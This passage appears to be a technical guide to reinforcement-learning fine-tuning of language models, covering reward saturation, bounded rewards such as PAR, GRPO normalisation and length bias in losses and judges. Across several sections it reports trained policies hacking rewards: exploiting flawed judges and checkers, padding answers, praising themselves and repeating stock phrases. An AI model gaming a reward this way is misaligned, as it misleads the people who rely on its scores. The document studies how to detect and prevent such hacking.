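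The method may therefore help when the reference is too strong, but not when the policy always beats it. Nan and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems and sampled 256 answers to each test problem. On AIME 2025, the average accuracy of a single answer was 10.9 percent, against 10.0 percent for GRPO. At least one of the 256 answers was correct for 18 of the 30 problems (60 percent), against 16 (53 percent) for GRPO. Because the extra sample makes the advantages in a group negative on average, they kept training stable by putting a tighter limit on updates that lower a response's probability than on those that raise it.

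For all-correct groups, Yang and colleagues tried the reverse, adding imaginary responses with a reward of zero. Every real response then gets the same positive advantage, which is 0.58 with eight real responses and three imaginary ones. Giving all of a policy's samples the same advantage has no effect on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. If the policy sometimes fails, the updates don't cancel completely, because all-correct groups exclude the failures. But when nearly every answer is correct, the remaining update is mostly noise.

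The results fit this. On Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO averaged 38.74, while adding 1, 2, 3 or 8 imaginary zeros gave lower averages of 36.60, 32.90, 35.87 and 32.36 respectively. The smaller model improved, reaching 30.70 with three zeros, so the method is not always harmful. But it would be a poor default, because a larger advantage adds no information about which response is better.

### Giving saturated rewards less weight

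When a run combines several rewards, it can also move its effort away from the saturated ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, propose this in a method called SA-MRPO. Like GDPO, it normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them up. It then multiplies the weight of each reward by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is the average reward in the batch as a fraction of the possible range, and γ sets how sharply the weight falls. Suppose the policy beats its reference 95 percent of the time and meets a second goal half the time. With γ at 0.75, the first reward's weight is multiplied by 0.11 and the second's by 0.59, so the first now counts less than a fifth as much relative to the second.

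Such a correction is useful when rewards are normalised separately. At a win rate of 95 percent, a third of groups of eight responses contain at least one loss. If seven responses win and one loses, the loser gets an advantage of −2.65 for that reward. Without the correction, a comparison that the model almost always wins would therefore still influence training strongly.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with rewards for correctness and brevity. The length reward was close to its maximum early on, and they looked at whether training would then turn to correctness. The results are averages over four mathematics benchmarks. SAW is another method that adjusts the weights during training, based on how much each reward varies.

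| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO was 7.3 points more accurate than GDPO, but its responses were three quarters longer, so part of the gain comes from putting less pressure on length. SA-MRPO was 2.5 points more accurate than SAW, whose responses were as long as its own. Each method had only two or three training runs, with standard deviations of about 2 points between runs.

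Nothing in the formula keeps the policy from getting worse at a goal it has already mastered. On two of four programming benchmarks, SA-MRPO passed more tests than GDPO but also produced more programs that crashed or failed to compile, and on a third it did worse on both measures. The method also measures saturation against the highest possible reward. If the policy can't get above 70 percent on a reward, for example because the judge makes mistakes, the formula treats the other 30 percent as room for improvement and keeps that reward's weight up.

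With a single reward, the weight has no effect. SA-MRPO normalises the combined advantages over the batch at the end, which cancels any common factor, and a group whose responses all have the maximum reward still gets advantages of zero.

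## Using saturation on purpose

Once a reward levels off, the policy learns little from further improvement. Fu and colleagues want this to happen because they trust a judge's highest scores least. Their judge was a reward model that picked the preferred response in about 70 percent of test pairs. They measured how strongly it preferred the policy's responses to the starting model's, then compared that preference with the win rate according to DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. The two figures rose together until the reward model's preference reached about 0.8. Above that, a higher preference no longer reliably meant a higher win rate.

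Errors at the top of the scale also do the most damage. Under a KL penalty, the weight that the best policy gives a response grows exponentially with its reward, so the highest-scoring responses dominate. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the best responses correctly, even if it gets the worst ones wrong. So where possible, making the judge more accurate at the top is better than flattening the reward there, which also discards whatever the judge gets right about very good responses.

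### Two forerunners

Two methods from 2024 led up to the reward that Fu and colleagues use. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes each response's reward and subtracts the mean score of up to five stored responses that the starting model gave to the same prompt. This contrastive reward has no ceiling, and subtracting a fixed number for each prompt doesn't change which policy is best. So any gain has to come from less noise or from other changes to the training, and Shen and colleagues also changed how PPO scales its rewards.

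A separate reward model judged a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way against ordinary PPO. With one stored response per prompt, the Llama model won 49.2 percent of chat comparisons, and with five it won 54.4 percent. On summaries, it won between 74 and 81 percent.

Shen and colleagues also prove that the average contrastive reward shrinks as the judge makes more errors, which they describe as a penalty on uncertainty. But raw scores shrink in the same way. If a judge passes a share c₀ of bad responses and fails a share c₁ of good ones, good responses score 1 − c₀ − c₁ higher on average than bad ones, with or without the subtraction.

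The second method does level off. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use

R = log σ(r − r_ref)

"Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models" calls a response good if it beats a reference response. From the goal of sampling only good responses, it derives the reward log σ(r − r_ref), where r is the response's score and r_ref is the reference's. This reward is almost linear in r far below the reference and almost flat far above it. Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. With a KL weight of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by only about 1.01. A person would hardly notice the difference in quality between the two,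 and a reward model probably can't measure it.

For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt. If the reference is too low, the reward levels off while responses are still poor. If it is too high, the reward never levels off. In their runs with a small PaLM 2 model, the log-sigmoid gave a higher win rate than raw scores at every distance from the starting model. It also reduced two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt made results worse.

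### Preference as Reward

The sigmoid reward of Fu and colleagues, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR), drops the logarithm:

R = σ(r − r_ref)

The name comes from reading this number as the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. With several references, PAR averages the probabilities. The initial policy generates the references, so the gaps start close to zero, where the sigmoid is steepest and the policy learns fastest.

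PAR is bounded at both ends, so a response ten points below its reference gets a reward of about 0, compared with about −10 from the log-sigmoid. Fu and colleagues argue that the bounds matter because PPO's critic is trained to minimise its squared error. Very large rewards make the critic's targets vary widely, which makes its predictions unreliable, and the advantages calculated from those predictions push the policy too far. In their runs, the critic's loss was steadier with PAR than with raw scores.

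They also prove that the variance of the critic's target cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount per token. With their γ of 0.999, that limit is a million, which is too loose to explain anything. Leaving aside the KL penalty, a simpler argument gives a limit of 0.25, because the judge's reward arrives only at the last token and lies between 0 and 1.

The sigmoid slows training at high scores but doesn't stop it. Fu and colleagues use a KL weight of only 0.005, so the best policy still raises the probability of a response with a reward of 0.999 about six times as much as that of a response with a reward of 0.99. A long enough run could therefore still exploit the judge.

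### One epoch on UltraFeedback

In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The table shows length-corrected win rates against the starting model and mean response lengths on AlpacaEval 2.0, along with scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

| Reward | Win rate | Mean length | MT-Bench |
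|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Score standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Reward model averaged from five | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
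| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The clipped reward failed even though it has a ceiling at every step. The ceiling is one standard deviation above the running mean, so it rises with the policy's scores and the reward never levels off. PAR's ceiling stays fixed because it depends on stored responses.

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range of scores seen so far. It does not flatten high scores, yet it came within 4 points of PAR. If scores span a range of 20, dividing by 20 has the same effect as making the KL penalty 20 times stronger. Most of PAR's gain in the first epoch may therefore come from shrinking the reward relative to the penalty. The second epoch is better evidence for the sigmoid, because PAR's win rate stayed high while those of min-max scaling and the averaged reward model fell.

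The log-sigmoid's poor result has a similar explanation. Its slope is steeper than PAR's at every score, so with the same KL weight it pushes harder towards high scores. Wang and colleagues tried many KL weights, and a larger one might have improved its result here.

The 0.1 percent figure exaggerates what PAR adds because it describes the raw-score run after its collapse, and an earlier checkpoint from that run would have done far better. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer during training, so the choice of when to stop matters less.

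PAR's responses were still 34 percent longer than the starting model's, even with the sigmoid and the penalty that every run included for exceeding a length limit. The trainer subtracts this penalty from the score before applying the sigmoid, so the sigmoid shrinks the penalty too. For a response six points ahead of the reference, a one-point length penalty lowers the reward by only 0.004. Subtracting the penalty after the sigmoid would keep it at full strength.

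### Ceilings and a shifted curve

Fu and colleagues tested the case for a bounded reward more directly in two-epoch runs. They capped the raw score in some runs, for example at 5, and raised the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 in others. A lower cap and a stronger penalty both reduced the reward model's score and improved the win rate. The results with caps support bounding the reward, but the stronger penalty improved the win rate without a bound, which suggests that any way of optimising less against this reward model would have helped.

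A bound does protect against one failure that a KL penalty can't prevent. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the penalty is not enough if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are too common. Capping the reward at 1 rules out such overestimates. However, the reward models examined there had light tails. The paper explains ordinary reward hacking by judge errors that are not independent of quality, so text that earns an undeserved high score may also be worse. The sigmoid does not remove these errors.

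A bounded reward can also fail. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, σ(3 · (gap − 3)), where the gap is the response's score minus the reference's. Early win rates were lower than with PAR, and reward hacking appeared later in training. They attribute these results to the curve's slow start and abrupt rise. At a gap of 0, the shifted curve has a slope of 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for PAR. At a gap of 3, its slope is 0.75, compared with 0.045 for PAR.

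The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 suggests another reason. The reward model became unreliable at a preference of about 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. The shifted curve gives 99 percent of its reward for gaps above that point, whereas PAR, which starts at 0.5, has already given 60 percent of its possible increase by then. A reward therefore has to flatten at about the point where the reward model becomes unreliable, and finding that point requires a second judge, here DeepSeek-V3.

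### A smaller benefit under GRPO

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared PAR with raw scores on the chat dataset HH-RLHF, using four base models and several algorithms. PAR helped most with algorithms that have a critic. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero with raw scores, while the PAR run stayed stable. Under A2C, a simpler algorithm that also has a critic, Gemma2-2B ended with a win rate of 40 percent with raw scores and about 74 percent with PAR.

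Under GRPO, raw scores and PAR were both fairly stable on the Gemma models. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent with raw scores but ended near 62 percent with PAR. On Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly better than PAR, at 84 percent against 81.

Fu and colleagues take this as support for their account, since GRPO has no critic to stabilise. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes most of the sigmoid's flattening. This division also makes raw scores safer, because with groups of five, no advantage can exceed 2 in size, however extreme the score. Their PPO normalises advantages too, but over the whole batch, so a saturated prompt still has less influence than the others.

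The paper does not test which explanation is right, because it has no GRPO run without the division. Testing PAR under RLOO, which has neither a critic nor the division, would help distinguish them. If PAR helped a lot there, the division would be the likely reason for its small effect under GRPO, and if it helped little, the likely reason would be the missing critic.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much GRPO's division can matter with a different kind of reward. Wang trained Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. The agent got a reward of 10 for completing a task, plus a small reward for predicting what it would see next, which could add at most 0.1 per attempt. But in groups where every attempt failed, the prediction reward was the main difference in reward between attempts, and the division scaled these small differences up into full-sized advantages.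 The agent learned to stay in predictable situations, and its success rate fell to about zero.

Removing only the division raised the success rate to 51.6 percent, compared with 49.5 percent for ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward. Cutting the weight of the prediction reward to a tenth did not prevent the collapse. Wang concludes that this kind of normalisation undoes the bound Fu and colleagues recommend. The experiment did not use PAR, but the arithmetic applies to any bounded reward.

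*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) independently tested PAR under GRPO and also found small gains. It trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and had a language model score the results from 0 to 1. PAR raised the smaller model's score from 0.835 to 0.849 and the larger one's from 0.867 to 0.876. On mathematics, the smaller model lost 0.5 points and the larger one gained 0.2. Those two differences are probably noise, because PAR shouldn't change the advantages when the reward is simply right or wrong. Such a reward has only two values, the sigmoid turns them into two other values, and dividing by the standard deviation then gives the same advantages as before.

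### What a plateau means

Fu and colleagues suggest using the plateau in PAR's reward as a signal to stop training. In their PPO runs, the win rate was high when the reward began to level off, and training already produces the reward curve. But the sigmoid levels off by design, whether the responses are improving or the policy is exploiting the judge. On Llama3.1-8B under GRPO, PAR's win rate fell while the reward model's raw score was still rising, so waiting for the raw score to level off would have been too late.

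The plateau's height is the first thing to check. At a reward of 0.6, the sigmoid is still steep, so a flat reward curve there means the policy has stopped improving by this judge's standard, or the learning rate or KL penalty is holding it back. An average over all prompts can hide this, so it helps to plot the gaps for each prompt.

Near the ceiling, the model may be finished, the reference exhausted or the judge fooled. These observations help to tell the three apart:

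| Observation | Finished model | Exhausted reference | Fooled judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge's gap before the sigmoid, or its win rate against a stronger reference | Flat | Rising | Usually rising |
| Different judge compares the latest checkpoint with one from the start of the plateau | About even | Latest wins | Latest loses |
| Stock phrases, padding and length | Stable | Mostly stable | Often spreading |

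The second row compares two checkpoints directly because a win rate against the starting model can saturate too.

A model can earn close to the maximum reward while getting almost every answer wrong. In a small experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of answers that an imperfect checker accepted from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The starting model was already exploiting the checker in more than half its answers, so the experiment shows how quickly training can amplify an existing exploit, but not how often models discover one.

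Exhaustion and exploitation can also occur together. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks. After 600 steps, all eight responses got full marks in 41.2 percent of groups, so the rubric could no longer rank the responses in those groups. But the judge could also give high marks to responses that merely claimed to be correct. Scores fell when a revised prompt made the judge quote supporting text for each criterion. Regrading a sample this way before writing a harder rubric shows whether the responses deserved their marks.

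A second judge is the most useful check during a run. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family regrades the policy's responses every 20 steps. A judge that always scores half a point too high has a higher score curve with the same shape, so the warning sign is the training judge's curve rising while the second judge's falls. This check misses flaws that both judges share. For example, if both overrate long answers, both curves rise as the answers get longer.

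The second judge also needs to be able to consider qualities that the first one ignores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a medical run in which judges using a rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. Human comparisons are a further safeguard. In the PAR paper, two authors compared 200 pairs of responses from one run. Their win rates for the policy were 70.0 and 71.5 percent, close to the automated judge's 68.5 percent.

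One possible stopping rule is to end a run after two successive falls in an outside evaluation. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on simulated training curves. It caught 99.3 percent of hacked runs and wrongly stopped 1.5 percent of healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3 percent and wrongly stopped 24.7 percent. But the simulated healthy runs kept improving to the end. On a true plateau, where only noise moves the scores, ten checkpoints contain two successive falls 77 percent of the time. The rule should therefore count only falls larger than the noise in the evaluation.

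A stronger reference won't help if the judge overrates a particular behaviour. The trainer can instead go back to an earlier checkpoint or penalise that behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) automates the second approach. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of responses, looks for suspicious patterns in the high-scoring ones and writes a penalty for them. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic".

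Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps with and without the penalties. On a counselling benchmark, the run without penalties peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last 50 steps, while the reward model's score kept rising. The run with penalties peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 over the last 50 steps. On creative writing, the penalties raised the peak from 58.9 to 62.1. They improved the best checkpoint as well as the last one, which PAR mostly did not do in its own experiments. However, they need a second model to read the responses and a third to apply the penalties to every response, whereas PAR needs only a stored score.

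## Finding out why responses are getting longer

Responses can get longer for four reasons, which push on length in different ways.

| Cause | Push on length |
|---|---|
| The task needs more reasoning | Longer, as long as correct answers are the longer ones |
| The judge prefers long text | Longer |
| The reward only compares current samples | None of its own, but it can hide growth and weaken a length penalty |
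| The loss divides by each response's length | Longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones |

Longer responses are desirable only if the task needs them. Finding the cause takes the least work if you check the logs and the loss code first, then test the judge, and run control experiments only if the cause is still unclear.

### Advantage times length

If the loss weights all tokens equally, you can check whether training favours the longer or shorter responses in a group by multiplying each response's advantage by its length in tokens and adding up the products. A positive sum means training favours the longer responses, and a negative sum means it favours the shorter ones.

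If a group has two correct answers of 300 tokens each and two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, GRPO gives the correct answers an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. The sum of advantage times length is 300 + 300 − 100 − 1,000 = −500, so training should make responses to this prompt shorter.

For right-or-wrong rewards, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, show that this sum equals

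G · (standard deviation of the rewards) · (mean length of correct answers − mean length of wrong ones)

In the example, that is 4 · 0.5 · (300 − 550) = −500. They reason that a positive advantage on any token before the last makes the policy more likely to continue, while a positive advantage on the end-of-text token makes it more likely to stop. They conclude that GRPO lengthens responses only when the correct ones are longer, so a policy can't increase its reward through length alone.

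The formula assumes that every response ends by itself. A response that hits the token limit usually counts as wrong, which raises the average length of wrong answers and so favours shorter responses. Raising the limit weakens this effect, and responses may start getting longer for this reason alone.

Longer correct answers are also only correlational evidence that the task needs more reasoning. The evidence is stronger if accuracy rises on the prompts whose answers grow. If answers grow just as much on problems the policy already solved every time, the growth probably has another cause.

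When a judge supplies the reward, the sum can be positive just because the judge gives longer text higher scores. Comparing only responses to the same problem with the same outcome helps to check for this. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) makes this comparison for a model whose scores serve as the reward in mathematics training. Long answers were wrong more often, which explained much of why they scored lower. But among answers to the same problem that were all correct or all wrong, score and length still had a correlation of −0.43, so this model tended to give shorter answers higher scores.

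Removing such a preference can overshoot. Without correction, training shortened responses by 35.2 percent. With three increasing strengths of correction, length changed by −4.2, +12.8 and +33.6 percent. If responses start getting longer after someone has "debiased" the judge, the judge may now favor longer responses.

### Two wrong answers

The length bias in the loss is easy to miss because it doesn't come from the reward. GRPO's original loss averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so averaging over tokens divides the response's contribution to the gradient by its length, L.

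Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each have an advantage of −1. Each token of the short answer gets a weight of −1/100 = −0.01, and each token of the long one gets −1/1,000 = −0.001, so the update pushes down the short answer's tokens ten times as hard. Both answers should become less likely, but the long one makes up a growing share of the wrong answers. For correct answers the weights are positive, so training favours the short ones.

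Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). Dr. GRPO divides the sum over tokens by a constant, such as the maximum response length, so both wrong answers get the same weight. It also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compares GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with each. Under GRPO, responses kept growing even after the reward's improvement slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this, and its wrong answers on five benchmarks were also much shorter. Dr. GRPO removes both the length divisor and the standard-deviation divisor, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the length divisor, but the derivation makes that divisor the more likely cause.

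An algorithm's name isn't enough to tell whether a run has this bias. PPO's published objective doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked did. Defaults also change between versions, so the answer depends on the installed version's code.

Dr. GRPO removes a bias by no longer dividing by response length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, mistakenly recommends that same division, in the form of averaging within each response, as the cure for the bias when responses get longer and accuracy stays flat.

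The bias doesn't always lengthen responses overall. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, short lists were more likely to have a positive advantage, and dividing by length reinforced them more strongly, so the model would have learned to report fewer objects.

### Baselines and length

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient when ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses. Dividing each response's term by its length generally makes that average nonzero. *TSBPO* (2026) gives a minimal example with two possible responses, one with one token and the other with two. Both get zero reward, but a positive baseline still makes the longer one more likely.

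Suppose a 100-token answer and a 1,000-token answer both earn 0, and the baseline is 0.5. Dividing by length gives them per-token weights of −0.005 and −0.0005, so training favours the long answer. Using the group's own mean as the baseline avoids this case, because that mean is zero when every answer in the group fails, but using a critic or the mean of the whole batch does not.

The bias can even lower accuracy. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, considers a policy with three possible responses:

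| Response | Length in steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 100 | 0.8 |

The one-step answer gets a hundred times the weight of the others. It takes probability mostly from the other correct answer, and the wrong answer also gains a little, so the expected update lowers the success rate. In this example, this happens only when the length ratio is above about 33.

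But a biased update isn't necessarily harmful. Schwab also proves that dividing by length never lowers the success rate, to first order, if the policy can adjust the probability of every response freely and the update is a natural gradient (one that measures steps by how much they change the probabilities). In a simulated task, the length-divided version lost reward at first but later overtook the undivided one.

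### Balanced Aggregation

The main alternative to averaging within each response is to average over all tokens in the group. Every token then has the same divisor, as in Dr. GRPO. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object in *Balanced Aggregation* that this makes the strength of the update depend on response length. If wrong answers are longer than correct ones, they contribute more tokens and dominate the update.

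Their method averages separately over all the tokens of the responses with positive advantages and all the tokens of those with negative advantages, then weights each average by the number of responses in its set. The table shows the weight of each token, in thousandths, for the group of four above.

| Averaging rule | Correct, 300 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | Effect on mean length |
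|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each response | 0.83 | −2.50 | −0.25 | Longer |
| Over all tokens | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.59 | Shorter |
| Balanced Aggregation | 0.83 | −0.45 | −0.45 | Shorter |

The last column assumes that the policy starts with equal probabilities for the four answers and can adjust each one freely. The direction is given by the sign of a sum, in which each answer's weight is multiplied by its length minus the mean of 425 tokens. With averaging within each response, the sum is positive because the strong push against the 100-token answer outweighs the other terms. Changing only the averaging rule can therefore reverse the direction of the length change.

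Balanced Aggregation gives both wrong answers the same weight, so it removes the extra weight that averaging over all tokens puts on long wrong answers. That extra weight may not be a bias, though, because the gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and a long response has more of them. Within a group, averaging over all tokens follows the ordinary policy gradient. Balanced Aggregation departs from it whenever correct and wrong answers differ in average length, so the argument for using it has to be that it makes training more stable.

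Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on each of two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps. The accuracies are averages over the four combinations of model and problem set and over six benchmarks.

| Averaging rule | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Within each response | 41.9% | 39.3% |
| Over all tokens | 42.1% | 38.4% |
| Balanced Aggregation | 42.2% | 40.2% |

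The rules' best checkpoints were almost equally accurate. Balanced Aggregation lost less accuracy by the end and had the most accurate final checkpoint in three of the four combinations. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show which rule keeps responses shortest.

Neither of the older rules was consistently better. Averaging over all tokens gave better peak results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose responses varied more in length. Averaging within each response mostly did better on Qwen3-1.7B, where the wrong answers were longer than the correct ones by a wider margin. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation, but results from two models are only weak evidence for it.

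Huang and colleagues' training curves also show whether updates push towards longer or shorter responses. When the loss averages over all tokens, its value at the start of an update is minus the sum of each response's advantage times its length, divided by the total number of tokens. In the example, it is 500/1,700 = 0.29. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this loss stayed far above zero, which they take as a sign of a skewed update. It also means that the responses with negative advantages were longer, so the update was pushing towards shorter responses.

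### Can an averaging rule be both correct and neutral?

In July 2026, Ding and colleagues examined when a rule can both follow the correct gradient and give long and short responses equal influence. Schwab notes that their analysis depends on explicit assumptions about which probabilities over responses the policy can represent (realizability).

A simple case shows why the goals conflict and why such assumptions matter. Suppose a policy can move probability from the 100-token wrong answer to the 1,000-token one without changing anything else. The expected reward stays the same, so a correct gradient must not push in either direction, which requires giving both answers the same total weight. Dividing by length gives the shorter answer ten times the weight of the longer one, so the gradient does push. Any other divisor that depends on length has the same problem.

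The argument fails if the policy can't make that move, for example because its parameters always raise or lower the probabilities of the two answers together. A real model shares its weights across all responses, so a proof that assumes each response's probability can be changed independently doesn't establish how much harm a given rule does in practice.

If wrong answers are getting longer during a run, the obvious first change is to use a constant divisor. However, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing GRPO's two divisions makes the gradient noisier. If training becomes unstable after this change, Balanced Aggregation is worth trying.

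### Training on length alone

If the loss is sound, the next possible cause to check is the judge. A control run that rewards only length can show how much the model has learned from the judge besides writing more. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on a reward model's scores, then repeated the training with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. Simulated human raters compared the trained models with the starting model on WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers.

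| Model | Mean tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 50% |
| Longest of eight samples from the starting model | 141 | 48% |
| Trained on the reward model | 230 | 58% |
| Trained on length only | 118 | 56% |
| Trained on length only, no KL penalty | 167 | 53% |

The length-only reward did nearly as well as the learned one. On two other datasets it did slightly better, scoring 64 percent to the learned reward's 63 on one and 59 percent to 58 on the other.

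Length alone does not explain this result, because the length-only model won more often than the longest of eight samples even though its answers were shorter. Training with a KL penalty must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive text, so the policy has to add description to reach the target length. The control still shows that the reward model contributed little that a crude length target could not.

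Another check, which needs no second run, is to compare rewards before and after training among responses of similar length. Singhal and colleagues did this by sorting responses into bands of 20 tokens. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so 98 percent of the gain came from longer responses. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, about half the gain remained within bands.

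These reward models date from 2023, and the one for WebGPT agreed with human preferences only 61.5 percent of the time. But the problem persisted in later work. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on scores from a 3-billion-parameter reward model. By step 60, the policy's responses were reaching the 1,024-token limit. For comparison, they also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on scores from PrefBERT, a small model that compares each response with a stored answer.

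| Model | Mean words | GPT-4 rating (of 5) | Human rating (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| Trained on the reward model | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| Trained on PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |

GPT-4 rated the two trained models equally, while people rated the verbose one below the untrained model. The human raters were four of the paper's authors, but they didn't know which model had written each response. A second judge therefore needs its own length test before anyone relies on it.

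One such test is to rewrite a few hundred responses to be longer without adding information, and count how often the judge prefers the longer version. A judge with no preference would choose it half the time, and a good judge would choose it less often.

### Correcting a score for length

A length-controlled score estimates how well the responses would score if they were no longer than the ones they are compared with. The usual method is to estimate the effect of length on the score by regression and subtract it.

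In their work on QRPO, Matrenok and colleagues measure each response's length relative to the stored responses to the same prompt, in standard deviations from their mean length. Because the stored responses never change, the average of this relative length rises when the policy's responses get longer. They also fit a line relating it to how much training has raised each response's probability.

The same kind of line can correct an average score. Suppose the judge's average score rises from 5 to 6 during training, while the average response length rises from the stored average to two standard deviations above it. If each extra standard deviation of length goes with 0.4 more points among responses to the same prompt, length accounts for 0.8 points of the gain, leaving 0.2.

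Win rates can be corrected for length in a similar way. AlpacaEval 2 fits a model of how the difference in length affects the log-odds of winning, then reports the win rate predicted for responses of equal length. For the Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, this correction reduced QRPO's lead over DPO from 31 percentage points (65.6 percent against 34.3) to 10.

The slope of the line and the average length measure different things, so both are worth logging. A method called SimPO produced shorter responses on average than DPO, but Matrenok and colleagues found that its policy favoured the longer responses to a prompt as strongly as DPO's did.

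Regression has two weaknesses. It removes the value of useful detail along with the effect of length, so it can underrate a model whose extra text helps. The slope may also be misleading if it is fitted on the wrong responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a correction to a reward model can remove the link between reward and length in a pooled dataset without removing it in the responses that optimisation selects. The slope therefore needs refitting on the policy's current responses, prompt by prompt.

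### Frozen opponents

Win rates within the group can't reveal growth that all samples share. Detecting it requires fixed opponents. Before the run, researchers can store several models' answers to a few hundred held-out prompts. At regular intervals, they can have a judge other than the training judge compare the policy's responses with these answers.

The opponents should differ in strength, so that some stay useful throughout the run, and in length, so that at every stage some write longer responses than the policy and some write shorter ones. Researchers can then plot the win rate against the difference in length. If the policy wins more often overall but no more often at any given difference, its responses have become longer but not otherwise better.

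This takes a fair number of comparisons. With 400, the standard error of a win rate near one half is 2.5 points. Dividing them into four equal groups by length difference raises it to 5 points per group, so a rise of 4 points in one group could easily be noise.

If two causes still fit the evidence, short training runs from the same checkpoint can help tell them apart. Each run should change one thing, such as the divisor in the loss or the judge, and continue until response lengths clearly differ.

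### Reading the responses

Measuring length shows that responses are growing, but finding out what the extra text contains requires reading them. In an example from Li and colleagues, the prompt asked for a response in 66 words. One response had 688 words, including a passage that praised its own "depth and insight", and another had 58. The reward model scored the long one 0.37 and the short one 0.22, while the human ratings were 1 and 4. Anyone who read a handful of such pairs would have noticed that the reward model was favoring responses that were too long.

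It is best to read responses to the same prompts at several checkpoints, including some of the longest wrong answers. Useful reasoning tries a new approach or finds an error. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" are weak evidence that a response does either. Liu and colleagues found that base models write these phrases before reinforcement learning. They also found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero writes them more often, but that its responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate than its other responses.

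### What to log

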